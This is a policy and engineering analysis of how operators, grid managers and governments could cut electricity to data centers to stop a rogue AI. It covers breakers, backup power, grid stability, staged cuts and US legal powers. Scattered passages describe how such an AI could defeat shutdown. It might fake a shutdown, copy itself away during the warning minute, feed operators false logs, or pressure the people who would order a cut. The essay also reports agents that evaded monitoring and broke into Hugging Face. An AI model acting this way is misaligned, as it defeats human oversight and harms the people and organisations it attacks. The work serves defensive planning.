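Losing power stops a chip's calculations and erases its working memory within moments, but it rarely damages the chip. Some power supplies, drives and connections fail when staff switch them back on, and at a large site even rare faults add up. If 0.5% of the 420,000 chips on a gigawatt campus did not restart, technicians would have 2,100 to repair or replace. There is also a small risk of an arc flash, in which current jumps between conductors. Worn or cracked equipment can cause an arc flash, which Malik reports could damage AI chips.

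Cooling is a greater danger if it fails while the chips are still running. Suppose a 200 kW rack has 100 liters of coolant and the outside cooling stops. Warming a liter of water by one degree Celsius takes about 4.2 kilojoules, so the coolant would warm by

200 ÷ (100 × 4.2) ≈ 0.48 °C per second,

or about 20 degrees in 42 seconds. The chips would slow down or switch off to protect themselves, but an operator would not want to depend on that. Staff should therefore cut power to the chips before the cooling, or to both at the same moment. If both lose power together, little new heat is produced and overheating is unlikely.

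Files already saved to disk, including the AI model itself, normally survive. A file that a server was writing when the power was cut may be incomplete, and a damaged index can make other files hard to recover. Servers that store important data often have small energy reserves that let drives finish writing.

A training run loses whatever it has done since its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and everything else needed to resume training. If a job on 16,000 chips saves a checkpoint every hour, a sudden cut wastes half an hour of work on average, or 8,000 chip-hours. Uptime Institute warns that losing an entire site can mean losing the model and starting over. That should happen only if the checkpoints are damaged, or if nobody saved them somewhere that survived.

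In an orderly shutdown, staff save a checkpoint, stop the programs, let the disks finish writing, switch off the servers and turn off the cooling last. A checkpoint for a model the size of Llama 3 405B would be about 5.7 terabytes, assuming training requires 14 bytes for each parameter. Storage that writes 100 gigabytes a second could save it in about a minute, well before the batteries ran out.

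A rogue AI could also use that minute, because an orderly shutdown goes through software and gives the AI warning. It might fake the shutdown, delete evidence or send a copy of itself elsewhere. Staff could reduce the risk of a copy escaping by first unplugging the site's outside network cables. They could then shut down in the normal order if they still trusted the software. Otherwise, they would have to cut the power abruptly and accept the losses.

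### What a reliable cut would need

A reliable cut has to remove the grid supply and the backup together. Staff would need to stop the generators from starting, disconnect any on-site plant, and open the breakers between the batteries and the servers. Those last breakers are the most useful because all power to the servers passes through them. In the design by Zheng and colleagues, the UPS reconnects automatically after half a second of normal voltage and returns to full grid power one second later. If only the grid supply were cut, anyone who closed the utility's breaker again would restore power to the site, so staff should lock breakers open.

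The switches also have to work by hand, without the site's computer network. Colgan and colleagues warn that an AI might compromise the systems that would carry out a shutdown order, or show its operators false readings so that they never give one. A mechanical switch solves the first problem but not the second, because someone still has to know that there is a reason to use it.

The cut must be complete, which is hard to guarantee. Suppose a gigawatt campus has 400 separate battery-backed sections of 2.5 MW each, and each section's breaker works 99.9% of the time. The chance that all 400 breakers open is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67%. One section left on could run around 130 AI servers with their cooling, which might be enough for a rogue AI to keep operating. When utilities curtail load in a shortage, by contrast, it hardly matters if one customer in 400 stays connected.

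Regular tests would find many of the faulty breakers beforehand. An operator could test one section at a time after moving its work elsewhere. An occasional test of a whole building would reveal power supplies missing from the drawings. Tests have to include the batteries and generators, because a utility's meter reads zero both when a site is off and when it is running on diesel. Scher and Thiergart suggest verifying a shutdown from the site's power draw and knowledge of its on-site generation, or possibly with thermal cameras.

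Rosenfeld's *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System* (2026) would go further and make disconnection the default. It proposes mechanical breakers with no internet connection at data centers, internet providers, mobile carriers and other large network sites. Once a week, at the same moment worldwide, each breaker would cut its site's power unless someone there had acted to prevent it in the previous three hours. An international body would set the standards, and each country would enforce them.

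An AI could not disable the breakers over a network, and inspectors could check them easily. If something killed or disabled the operators, the power would go off without anyone having to order it. Rosenfeld hopes an AI that knew this would hesitate to remove the people who keep it running.

But he does not mention backup power. He would put the breakers on each site's power inputs, and tripping one on the grid input would only start the generators. To cut power to the servers, a breaker would have to sit between them and the batteries. He also suggests starting with software switches until the hardware is ready, but these would lack the hardware's main advantage.

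Operators would also start giving the weekly confirmation out of habit. An operator who saw nothing wrong would keep the power on, as OpenAI's staff presumably would have done in the week its agents attacked Hugging Face. An AI could deceive or pay the operator, and even without doing either, it might have up to a week before the next cut. Rosenfeld accepts that people might not recognize an emergency in time, and that an AI with physical machines might stop the breakers from tripping or turn the power back on.

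Accidental shutdowns would also be common. If 10,000 sites each needed 52 confirmations a year and operators missed one confirmation in 10,000, there would be 52 accidental shutdowns a year. Some would affect phone networks and internet providers, which people would need in a real emergency. A version limited to buildings full of AI chips, with the weekly deadlines spread over different days, would avoid much of this harm. But it would be less effective against an AI that had already spread to ordinary servers, which is why Rosenfeld wanted to include the rest of the internet.

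## What a sudden loss of data-center demand does to the grid

When a utility opens the breaker to a data center, the grid loses that load immediately, whether the chips inside stop or keep running on diesel. Accidental losses of data-center load are therefore good evidence of what a deliberate power cut would do to the grid. Groups of data centers in Virginia have switched to backup power together at least three times since 2024. The largest of these events took about 3.8 GW, three times the load of the biggest AI campus, off the grid in just over a minute, and the grid kept running. It might not keep running if every data center in a region disconnected suddenly.

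### Why losing load is dangerous

Power plants cannot reduce their output instantly, so a sudden loss of load leaves a surplus of power that raises the grid's frequency. Voltage also rises, because lightly loaded lines push it up.

Power plants have protective devices that disconnect them if frequency or voltage goes too high, because a turbine that spins too fast can crack its blades and high voltage can break down insulation. A few disconnections can help by removing some of the surplus power. But if too many plants disconnect, the surplus becomes a shortage, which can lead to cascading failures. Plants that disconnect because of high voltage can also raise the voltage further, as happened in Spain in April 2025.

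The initial rate at which the frequency rises, in hertz per second, is

f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S).

- f₀ is the normal frequency, 60 hertz in North America.
- ΔP is the lost load, in gigawatts.
- S is the total rated capacity of the generators that are spinning in step with the grid, also in gigawatts.
- H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the energy in their rotors could supply that full capacity.

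H × S is therefore the total energy in the rotors. The 2 is there because a rotor's energy depends on the square of its speed, so spinning 1% faster takes about 2% more energy.

With H = 4 seconds, losing 1.5 GW of demand on a 500 GW system makes the frequency rise at 60 × 1.5 / (2 × 4 × 500), or about 0.02 hertz per second. The table compares this system, which is similar in scale to the eastern US grid, with a 60 GW system, which is similar in scale to the Texas grid.

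| Load lost | 500 GW system | 60 GW system |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 GW | 0.02 hertz per second | 0.19 hertz per second |
| 5 GW | 0.08 hertz per second | 0.63 hertz per second |

The four-second figure may be too high for Texas. It implies 240 gigawatt-seconds of energy in the rotors, but ERCOT (2026) used about 201 in one study case and 174 in another. At 174, losing 5 GW of demand would raise the frequency by 0.86 hertz per second. In *Inertia* (2018), ERCOT expects this stored energy to decline as conventional plants are replaced by wind, solar and batteries, which connect to the grid through electronics rather than heavy rotors.

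The formula covers only the first moments, before other plants start to reduce their output. An accident in West Texas in December 2022 shows how much those reductions help. About 1,560 MW of load disappeared after a fault that took unusually long to clear, most of it at oil and gas sites and other ordinary customers. *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024* (Gravois, 2025) reports that the frequency peaked at 60.235 hertz and took more than 12 minutes to recover, and that 112 MW of generation disconnected. Assuming the grid had 200 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy that night, the frequency would have passed that peak after about a second if nothing had slowed its rise.

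### Virginia in July 2024 and February 2025

NERC's *Incident Review* describes the first of the Virginia accidents. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Circuit breakers disconnected the line within a few hundredths of a second, then automatically reconnected it several times, because many faults clear by themselves. This fault persisted, so the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than 0.07 seconds, but the voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

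Many data centers switch from batteries back to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers from such a dip. But some of the Virginia sites had a control that counts dips and, typically after three in a minute, keeps the site on backup power until staff reconnect it by hand (NERC 2025). About 1,260 of the 1,500 MW left the grid at the third dip and stayed off for hours. Some sites had flywheels coupled to diesel engines instead of batteries, and staff usually have to reconnect those by hand too.

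The frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators brought it down by disconnecting capacitors. NERC judged that neither rise was dangerous. It was more concerned that operators had not expected the loss. Operators plan for the sudden loss of a large power plant, but they had never seen so much load disappear after a single fault.

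Mughees and colleagues found that the loss was spread across roughly 60 load points at 25 to 30 substations, or about 25 MW per load point. They disconnected together because their equipment reacted to the same dips in the same way. A commentary in Power Magazine attributes this to copied designs and one-sided incentives, since switching to batteries costs a data center nothing, while losing a rack is expensive.

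A second sudden loss of data-center demand occurred on February 17, 2025, less than six weeks after NERC published its review. PJM, the region's grid operator, puts it at about 1,500 MW, the same as the first, while *Practical Guidance and Considerations for Large Load Interconnections* (Thomas, Quint and Baker, 2025) gives 1,800 MW. Another fault on a high-voltage line triggered the loss, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in MishTalk's *A New Threat to the Grid, a Sudden Drop in Demand*. Mike Bryson, a senior vice president at PJM, told the newspaper that the loss had caused concern but not an emergency, and asked, "what if that happens for 3,000 megawatts or 5,000 megawatts?"

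### The 3.8 GW loss of July 2026

PJM's grid suddenly lost 2,970 MW of data-center demand on July 22, 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a set of slides, includes preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility. A wire pulled out of its fitting on a 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the connection overheat. Breakers isolated the fault correctly, but they tried again to reconnect the line, and the data centers switched to backup power.

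That loss raised the voltage, and about a minute later the high voltage made another 1,099 MW switch. (The two figures add up to more than 3.8 GW, probably because some load had returned in between.) A deliberate power cut could have the same effect, so operators could lose considerably more load than they meant to disconnect.

PJM's total load fell from almost 100 GW to 96.2 GW. Exports to neighboring regions rose by about 3.2 GW in half a minute, so most of the surplus left PJM's territory. Being able to export a surplus like this is a large advantage of belonging to a big grid. The frequency peaked at only 60.092 hertz, and PJM brought its imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, while the rules allow 30. The data centers returned to the grid within half an hour.

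| Accident | Load lost | Peak frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, December 2022 | 1,560 MW | 60.235 hertz |
| Virginia, July 2024 | 1,500 MW | 60.047 hertz |
| Virginia, July 2026 | 3,800 MW | 60.092 hertz |

For about the same loss of load, frequency rose five times as far in Texas as it did in Virginia in 2024. Voltage is therefore likely to cause trouble on the eastern grid before frequency does. In July 2026, nearby generators absorbed some of the extra reactive power, and some capacitors disconnected automatically. Operators also connected two reactors, coils that lower voltage, but the first came on about two and a half minutes after the initial loss. In Spain, the complete blackout came 27 seconds after the first transformer disconnected. If Virginia's voltage had risen as fast as Spain's, the reactors would have come on too late.

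Smaller losses are now common. Mughees and colleagues report 26 losses of more than 100 MW each in Texas between January 2023 and September 2025. All were at cryptocurrency mines, which use similar electronics to data centers but often have no backup power. Power Magazine reports that NERC, in its 2026 review, counted two losses of more than 1 GW at data centers in 2025.

### How much a grid can lose at once

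ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, could lose up to 3,200 MW of load at once without risking unstable frequency, according to *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load* (Huang, 2026). In an earlier study, ERCOT (2025) used a limit of 2,600 MW.

How much demand the grid can safely lose at once depends on the energy stored in spinning rotors and on how far the running plants can reduce their output. Both are rarely low at the same time. On a windy night, fewer heavy rotors are spinning, but wind farms can cut their output quickly. According to ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025), the most limiting case engineers could find in past records was 2:47 a.m. on March 12, 2024, when plants had very little room to reduce output. The engineers also assumed that the lost load would not come back. At most other times the grid could probably withstand a larger loss, though ERCOT had not yet worked out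 how much larger.

The Texas grid may soon face losses well above the limit. *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads* (Cheng, 2026) identifies four groups of large customers, mostly computing sites, in which a single fault could disconnect between 5,438 and 5,957 MW if every site were using its full approved capacity. None of the groups yet draws more than 3,200 MW. If one does, ERCOT may have to restrict how much power the sites in that group use, according to ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026).

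Huang finds no easy technical fix. New transmission equipment would not prevent most of the losses in ERCOT's tests, and paying power plants or batteries to absorb surplus power quickly would not solve the problem either. ERCOT has had more success with rules on the layout of new sites. For projects that applied in June 2025 or later, no single wiring fault may disconnect more than 1,000 MW.

Neither PJM nor Wharton gives a limit on how much load the eastern grid can suddenly lose, but the grid survived a loss of 3.8 GW on a summer morning in the 2026 accident. Smaller grids can withstand only smaller losses. A presentation by ERCOT (2025) lists three losses of data-center load in Ireland, the largest of which was 321 MW.

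### New rules for data centers

Engineers want data centers to "ride through" brief disturbances, meaning that they stay connected or return promptly afterwards. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs the PJM committee that discussed the July accident, thinks the sites disconnect too early. He compares them to wind and solar plants, which once had similarly sensitive settings.

Until now, regulators have mostly relied on advice. NERC issued a formal recommendation on large loads in September 2025, according to Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation*, and in January 2026 it published a second incident review, on cryptocurrency mines (NERC 2026). NERC's reliability standards still do not cover data centers. On July 16, 2026, six days before the largest accident, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for them by December 31.

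That first set will cover connection requirements and the technical data that grid planners need, including how a site behaves when voltage drops, but it will not require data centers to ride through disturbances. NERC's draft would also make owners and operators register if their sites draw at least 50 MW and connect at 100 kV or more. PJM expects minimum ride-through rules in 2027. Texas has proposed its own ride-through rules, but they would exempt most existing sites and many that are about to open.

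Ride-through rules would make the second wave of disconnections less likely after a deliberate cut, because other data centers nearby would tolerate a larger rise in voltage. They would not reduce the initial loss of load, because a site cannot stay connected once the utility has opened its breaker. The register and the technical data might be just as useful, because an operator planning a cut would know whom to call and how much load each site could take off the grid.

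### Cutting the load in stages

Power plants can follow a load that falls gradually. If a gigawatt campus shut down evenly over ten minutes, demand would fall by 100 MW a minute, and a large grid handles changes of that size every morning and evening.

In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, Arizona, the software company Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours at times of peak demand. Its software slowed or paused less urgent jobs and let the others continue. The trial showed that an AI cluster can reduce its demand when the grid is strained and still do useful work, but it was tiny. At about 10 kW for each eight-chip server, the cluster would have drawn around 330 kW, so the reduction was roughly 80 kW. The demand lost in the July 2026 accident was more than 40,000 times larger. The method also depends on software that a rogue AI might control.

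Existing procedures for reducing larger customers' load are slow. On February 19, 2025, PJM called on customers around Ashburn, Virginia, which has many data centers, to reduce their load. *Non-PAI Load Management Event in DOM_ASHBURN Subzone* (O'Neill, 2025) shows that some had 30 minutes to start and others had two hours. Most of that time is for people to make arrangements, since the chips can change their power draw within a second.

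If the sites did not cooperate, a grid operator could disconnect them in blocks and wait for frequency and voltage to settle after each one. PJM needed nine minutes to rebalance after a loss of demand in 2026. If it cut 3 GW every 15 minutes, it could remove 12 GW in 45 minutes. Texas took longer to recover from a smaller loss, so 2 GW every 20 minutes might be more realistic there. At that rate, removing 10 GW would take 80 minutes.

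However, a rogue AI could use those minutes to copy itself to sites that still had power, unless staff had already disconnected the outside networks. Cutting power first at the sites where people had found the AI would also reduce the risk.

Another approach would be to move data centers onto their own generators in stages, over an hour or so, before stopping the chips. Staff at every site could then open the breakers between the batteries and the servers at the same time. The grid would lose no demand at that moment because the data centers would already be off it. Data centers test their generators regularly, so the move might not alert the AI. This approach would need loyal and well-coordinated staff at every site, and it would not work at places like Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, where the AI chips have no backup power.

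### How many gigawatts at once

When operators in Texas deliberately cut load, they have to leave room for more load to disconnect by itself. In Virginia in July 2026, the second wave of disconnections was 37% as large as the first. If a cut in Texas set off a second wave of the same proportion, operators could disconnect at most about 2.3 GW (3.2 / 1.37) while keeping the total loss within 3.2 GW. They might be able to disconnect more at a favorable hour.

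The eastern grid could probably survive losing about 3 GW of demand, even in one area, because the first wave in 2026 removed roughly that much. It could lose more if the sites were far apart, since surplus power spreads across the whole grid while high voltage stays mostly local. The hardest case would be Northern Virginia, where one cluster of data centers can draw up to 4.2 GW and another up to 2.2 GW. Cutting off both at full load would remove 6.4 GW before any second wave, and no accident so far shows whether the grid would survive that.

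Losing any single AI campus operating today would stay within these limits, so risk to the grid is not a good reason to hesitate to cut off one site. That could change as campuses grow. Microsoft's Wisconsin campus should need nearly 3 GW, including cooling, in 2028. Cutting off every large computing site in Texas at once would already exceed the limits. Gravois reports that the large loads ERCOT had approved under its newer connection process had drawn as much as 3,352 MW at one time by May 2025. More than 90% of those loads were data centers or cryptocurrency mines, and more have connected since. Rosenfeld's proposed breakers would all trip at the same moment if nobody reset them, so they would endanger the Texas grid unless their timing were staggered.

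Planning could raise how much demand operators can safely cut. With even ten minutes' notice, they could lower the output of some power plants, start others that can reduce their output quickly, disconnect capacitors and connect reactors. The grid would then start with a slightly low voltage and plenty of room to absorb a surplus. If there was no notice, automatically switched reactors would help. Operators would also need a list of sites grouped into blocks, with a limit on each block updated as conditions change, because a cut that is safe on a busy afternoon may be too large at 3 a.m.

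The plan also has to cover reconnection. In the simulation by Zheng and colleagues, the cooling motors of a 100 MW site normally draw 20 MW but briefly draw 50 MW or more when they restart. If 30 such sites reconnected at the same time, their motors alone would draw about 0.9 GW more than usual, so operators would have to restore the sites one block at a time.

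## Who could order a power cut, and how fast

Grid operators could safely disconnect any single AI campus that exists today, but they would need an order from someone with legal authority. Utilities generally have a duty to serve their customers, and their staff have no way to judge whether an AI is dangerous. Colgan and colleagues, writing for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab in October 2026, concluded that if an AI escaped its operators' control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut its electricity quickly enough.

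If they are right, the legal premise of the power-cut claim is currently false, even for sites where a cut would be technically feasible. Members of Congress have proposed new powers to stop an AI, but the most detailed of their bills does not mention electricity.

### Six steps, with electricity last

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control AI in a sequence, in which people would start with the more precise and cheaper measures and escalate as those failed.

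| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the AI | The developer, or the company using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it from networks and cancel its credentials voluntarily | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies run on hardware that the developer does not control |
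| 4 | Shut down the facility | The data center's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, and the building's operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI runs in another country |

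AI agents have already caused problems at the lowest two steps. Some have shown signs in testing that they may be able to evade monitoring, and some have acquired and used accounts that their operators did not know about.

A capable AI could cause several of the first five steps to fail, for example by persuading or threatening the people who would order a shutdown. Colgan and colleagues therefore regard a combined failure as something a hostile AI would try to arrange. Treating the failures as independent would greatly understate the risk. If each step failed one time in ten, that assumption would give only a 1-in-100,000 chance of all five failing together.

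The ladder ranks the steps by precision and cost, not by how well they stop the chips. The operator's staff can disconnect the backup batteries and generators, while a utility that cuts grid power only causes them to start. An official who wanted the machines off would therefore do better to compel the operator (step 4) than to call the utility (step 6).

### A rogue agent on rented servers

The white paper considers a moderately dangerous AI that runs on identifiable hardware and whose software no developer can shut down. It leaves aside threats to civilization because officials facing one might quickly disregard the legal obstacles.

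In one example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations, and runs it as an agent. The firm leases capacity for this in a colocation data center, which many companies share. The license limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the model's developer no control over the modified agent or the servers.

Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what to cancel. It extracts payments it calls consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders. It feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

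The developer cannot stop this agent, and the firm doesn't know that it should stop it. The utility could disconnect the building, but every other tenant would lose grid power too, and the agent would keep running on batteries and diesel. That leaves the building's operator, who could switch off the firm's racks in minutes. Its contract with the firm may well allow this if a tenant is attacking other networks. The operator would mainly worry about being sued if the accusation proved false, so legal protection for operators who act in good faith on an official request might help more than new legal authority over utilities.

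If nobody cuts the power voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts, and they call disconnection from the grid a weak backstop at best. They identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty finding the hardware, backup power on the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules do not provide for the urgent disconnection of an industrial site, and that their drafters did not imagine a computing facility could harm people thousands of miles away. A utility can usually disconnect a customer at once if faulty wiring is about to start a fire, but this does not help when the wiring is safe and the danger is an AI attacking a distant hospital.

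A federal judge can quickly issue a temporary restraining order, without hearing the other side, if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. There is a precedent for using a court order to take servers offline. In 2011, Microsoft obtained one against the operators of Rustock, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and US marshals helped it seize servers from hosting companies in seven cities. But Microsoft had prepared that case for months, and the programs on the servers could not detect news of the case or move themselves to other machines.

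If investigators need a day to trace the agent's servers, a judge needs six hours to issue an order, and the marshals need another two hours to reach the building, the whole process takes 32 hours. A model of 810 gigabytes, the size of Llama 3 405B, takes about 11 minutes to copy over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second. If Congress let an official issue the order in one hour instead of six, the process would still take 27 hours. Faster legal authority would therefore help only if the agent could not copy itself, did not know that anyone was coming, or had already lost its network connection. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device, and that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an AI that can restart elsewhere before people detect it and issue an order.

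Legal delay would do the most damage early on, when a power cut would work best. In its first days, when it still had only one set of servers, a dangerous AI might look like an ordinary hacking case. Once the danger was obvious, a president would probably order the cut and let the lawyers argue later, but by then the AI could have spread to places where a power cut would not reach it.

### Emergency powers meant for shortages

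Officials and grid operators already have some authority over large electricity customers, and they have been seeking more. The best-known law is Texas's Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed on June 20, 2025. His press secretary said he signed it so that ERCOT could "effectively manage energy to meet rising demand", according to an article reprinted in The Spokesman-Review. The law requires customers above 75 MW to draw less power from the grid during emergencies, without payment, according to Compute Law Blog. It applies to newly connected sites, and ERCOT can have a customer run its backup generators instead of reducing its computing.

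In August 2026, the grid operator PJM proposed that when supply ran dangerously low, it would notify utilities to reduce or transfer the load of data centers and other large customers before anyone cut off households. A Reuters report quoted on Slashdot describes this as forcing data centers onto their backup generators. PJM acknowledged that it currently lacks the authority to curtail these sites itself and would need cooperation from others.

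The federal government has a broader emergency power under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary order temporary changes in how companies generate and deliver electricity during a war or an emergency. According to Spotlight PA (2026), the Energy Department has generally used such orders to let power plants run as much as they can in heat waves and cold snaps. Recent orders also cover data centers. Bloomberg Law's *Top US Grid Gets OK to Divert Data Center Power to Households* (2026) reports that during a cold snap in January, Energy Secretary Chris Wright authorized PJM to direct data centers and factories to switch on their backup generators. The department gave grid operators a similar power the following summer, but they told Spotlight PA in July that the heat had not yet forced them to use it.

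These measures all aim to free up electricity for other customers, so they succeed even if a data center switches to diesel and keeps running. If PJM called on a 100 MW site to switch to its generators, 100 MW would become available to households, but a rogue AI inside would keep all its chips running. The switch might even help the AI, because the site would no longer depend on the grid when officials discovered the AI had gone rogue.

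The legal trigger also does not fit a rogue AI. Section 202(c) lists sudden increases in demand, shortages of electricity, fuel or equipment, and then "other causes". An energy secretary might argue that a rogue AI was one of those other causes, but courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it. The section also authorizes orders to generate and deliver electricity, and reading that as a power to withhold electricity from one customer would be a stretch.

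Recent administrations have been willing to stretch section 202(c). *The President and the Power Grid*, an essay in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes how the Energy Department used it in May 2025 to stop a Michigan utility from closing an old power plant on schedule. The essay relates such orders to recent Supreme Court decisions on how to interpret statutes and on presidents' use of emergency powers. A secretary who used the section against an AI company could expect a lawsuit, but the data center might lose power before a judge ruled.

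Since 2015, section 215A of the same act has allowed the energy secretary to issue emergency orders without notice or a hearing if the president declares a grid security emergency, which can include a malicious electronic attack. The section could apply to a rogue AI that was attacking the grid. But the orders must serve to protect or restore the grid's reliability, so it would be hard to use them against an AI that was robbing banks or designing a weapon.

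Federal and state governments also disagree about who may regulate a data center's electricity. The Federal Power Act has divided authority between them since 1935, and states have the main role in regulating supply to end users, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The Energy Department has argued that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can set standard procedures for connecting data centers to the grid. Mark Christie, a former FERC chairman and former Virginia utility regulator, told Law360 that this would be "a great intrusion on state authority". That dispute is over routine procedures for new customers, and an order to cut off an existing customer would be far more contentious. A utility that received conflicting orders from a federal agency and its state commission would probably wait for a court to decide.

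### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House. The bill would create a clear federal power to stop an AI. The details below come from the draft that Lieu published, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which is dated July 13.

The bill covers AI systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing at market prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Each company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

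The secretary of homeland security could order a company to act after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, which means any one of the following:

- The AI sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
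- It concealed a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts if it happens during structured testing. An order has to be proportionate to the incident, so the secretary might first tell the company to slow the AI down or block one group of users.

The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its activity records, tell users where possible, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Officials would then verify this, inspecting the site if necessary. The company could ask the secretary within 48 hours to reconsider, but the request would not suspend the order. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day. For a company earning the minimum of $500 million a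 year, the maximum fine for one day would equal about 15 days' revenue.

An order under this bill could be very quick if the company cooperated and its controls still worked, but it would be less useful if the company refused. Homeland Security could impose the fines only after giving the company notice and the opportunity for a hearing. To force the company to obey, it would have to ask the attorney general to sue. The dispute would then go to court, where Colgan and colleagues think the process would end up anyway.

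The bill would probably not cover the agent in their example either. The firm running that agent is mid-sized, uses it for its own operations, and might earn far less than $500 million. The model's developer is large enough but has no control over the agent. Homeland Security could widen the definitions, which the bill requires it to update every year, but it would have to do so before the emergency.

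The exception for testing creates another gap. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the test ended when the agents escaped the controlled environment. Officials would not want to settle that question while the agents were still running.

Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a safeguard against systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Two weeks later, Lieu (2026) called for Congress to pass it before the end of the year because AI agents were already hacking other companies. He also said the bill as written would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. That is a large omission, though perhaps a realistic one, since the developer of such a model cannot stop copies on other people's computers.

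When Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, Roll Call (2026) reported that lawmakers had not agreed on a federal framework for AI. The bill was still a proposal in mid-November. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### The Senate and California

In September 2026, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, tried to advance his AI Emergency Button Act quickly by asking the Senate for unanimous consent, according to the Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single senator can block such a request by objecting, and Rand Paul did. Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, called this attempt the latest in a series of failed efforts to advance AI legislation.

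Kennedy's bill would have required companies to build an emergency off button for superintelligent models, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*. Paul replied that Congress could kill innovation if it rushed to act before it understood the technology. The day before the attempt to bring the bill to a vote, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that none of the Senate's three main AI bills had a timetable for a vote.

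*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists other proposals of this kind, including Senate bill 5417, a House bill from Representative Tom Kean, and an executive order that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued on September 18. Newsom's order aims to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch.

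California's effort may be more relevant to electricity than the federal bills. State regulators already supervise the utilities that serve most of California's data centers, so a state rule about disconnecting a customer would avoid much of the dispute over federal authority. But the rule would cover only sites in California, and many of the largest AI campuses are in states such as Texas, Indiana and Virginia.

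### Which of these powers reach the electricity

CSET describes kill switches at several levels, from the chips and buildings that run an AI to the software and networks through which it acts. The person or company with technical control of the switch at each level, which CSET calls the intervention owner, may not be the AI's developer. Each level has narrow and broad options. At the network level, a provider can block one address or many, and at the infrastructure level, staff can cut power to one chip or a whole data center.

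Whoever orders a shutdown therefore has to know where the incident comes from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to contact them, and how to check that it worked. Even an order with clear legal authority achieves nothing if it goes to the wrong owner. The table shows how the main existing and proposed powers measure up to these requirements.

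| Power | Trigger | Who would have to act | Would the chips stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas law of 2025 | Grid emergency | Large customers and their utilities | Not if the site runs on backup power |
| PJM plan of 2026 | Shortage of supply | Utilities and data centers | No, the load moves to backup power |
| Section 202(c) orders | Emergency, usually a shortage | Grid operators and large customers | No, as used so far |
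| Court order | Proof of harm or a broken law | Whoever the judge names | Yes, if it names the building's operator |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | A covered incident | The AI company | Yes, if the company can still control the AI |

Only the powers over large electricity customers deal directly with electricity, and none of them is designed to stop a computer. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act has that purpose, but it works through software and user access. The Secretary of Homeland Security could perhaps order a company to switch off the power at its own data center, because the bill's list of possible actions is not exhaustive. But a company that rents its servers does not own the power switch, and the bill gives the secretary no power over the data center's owner or the utility.

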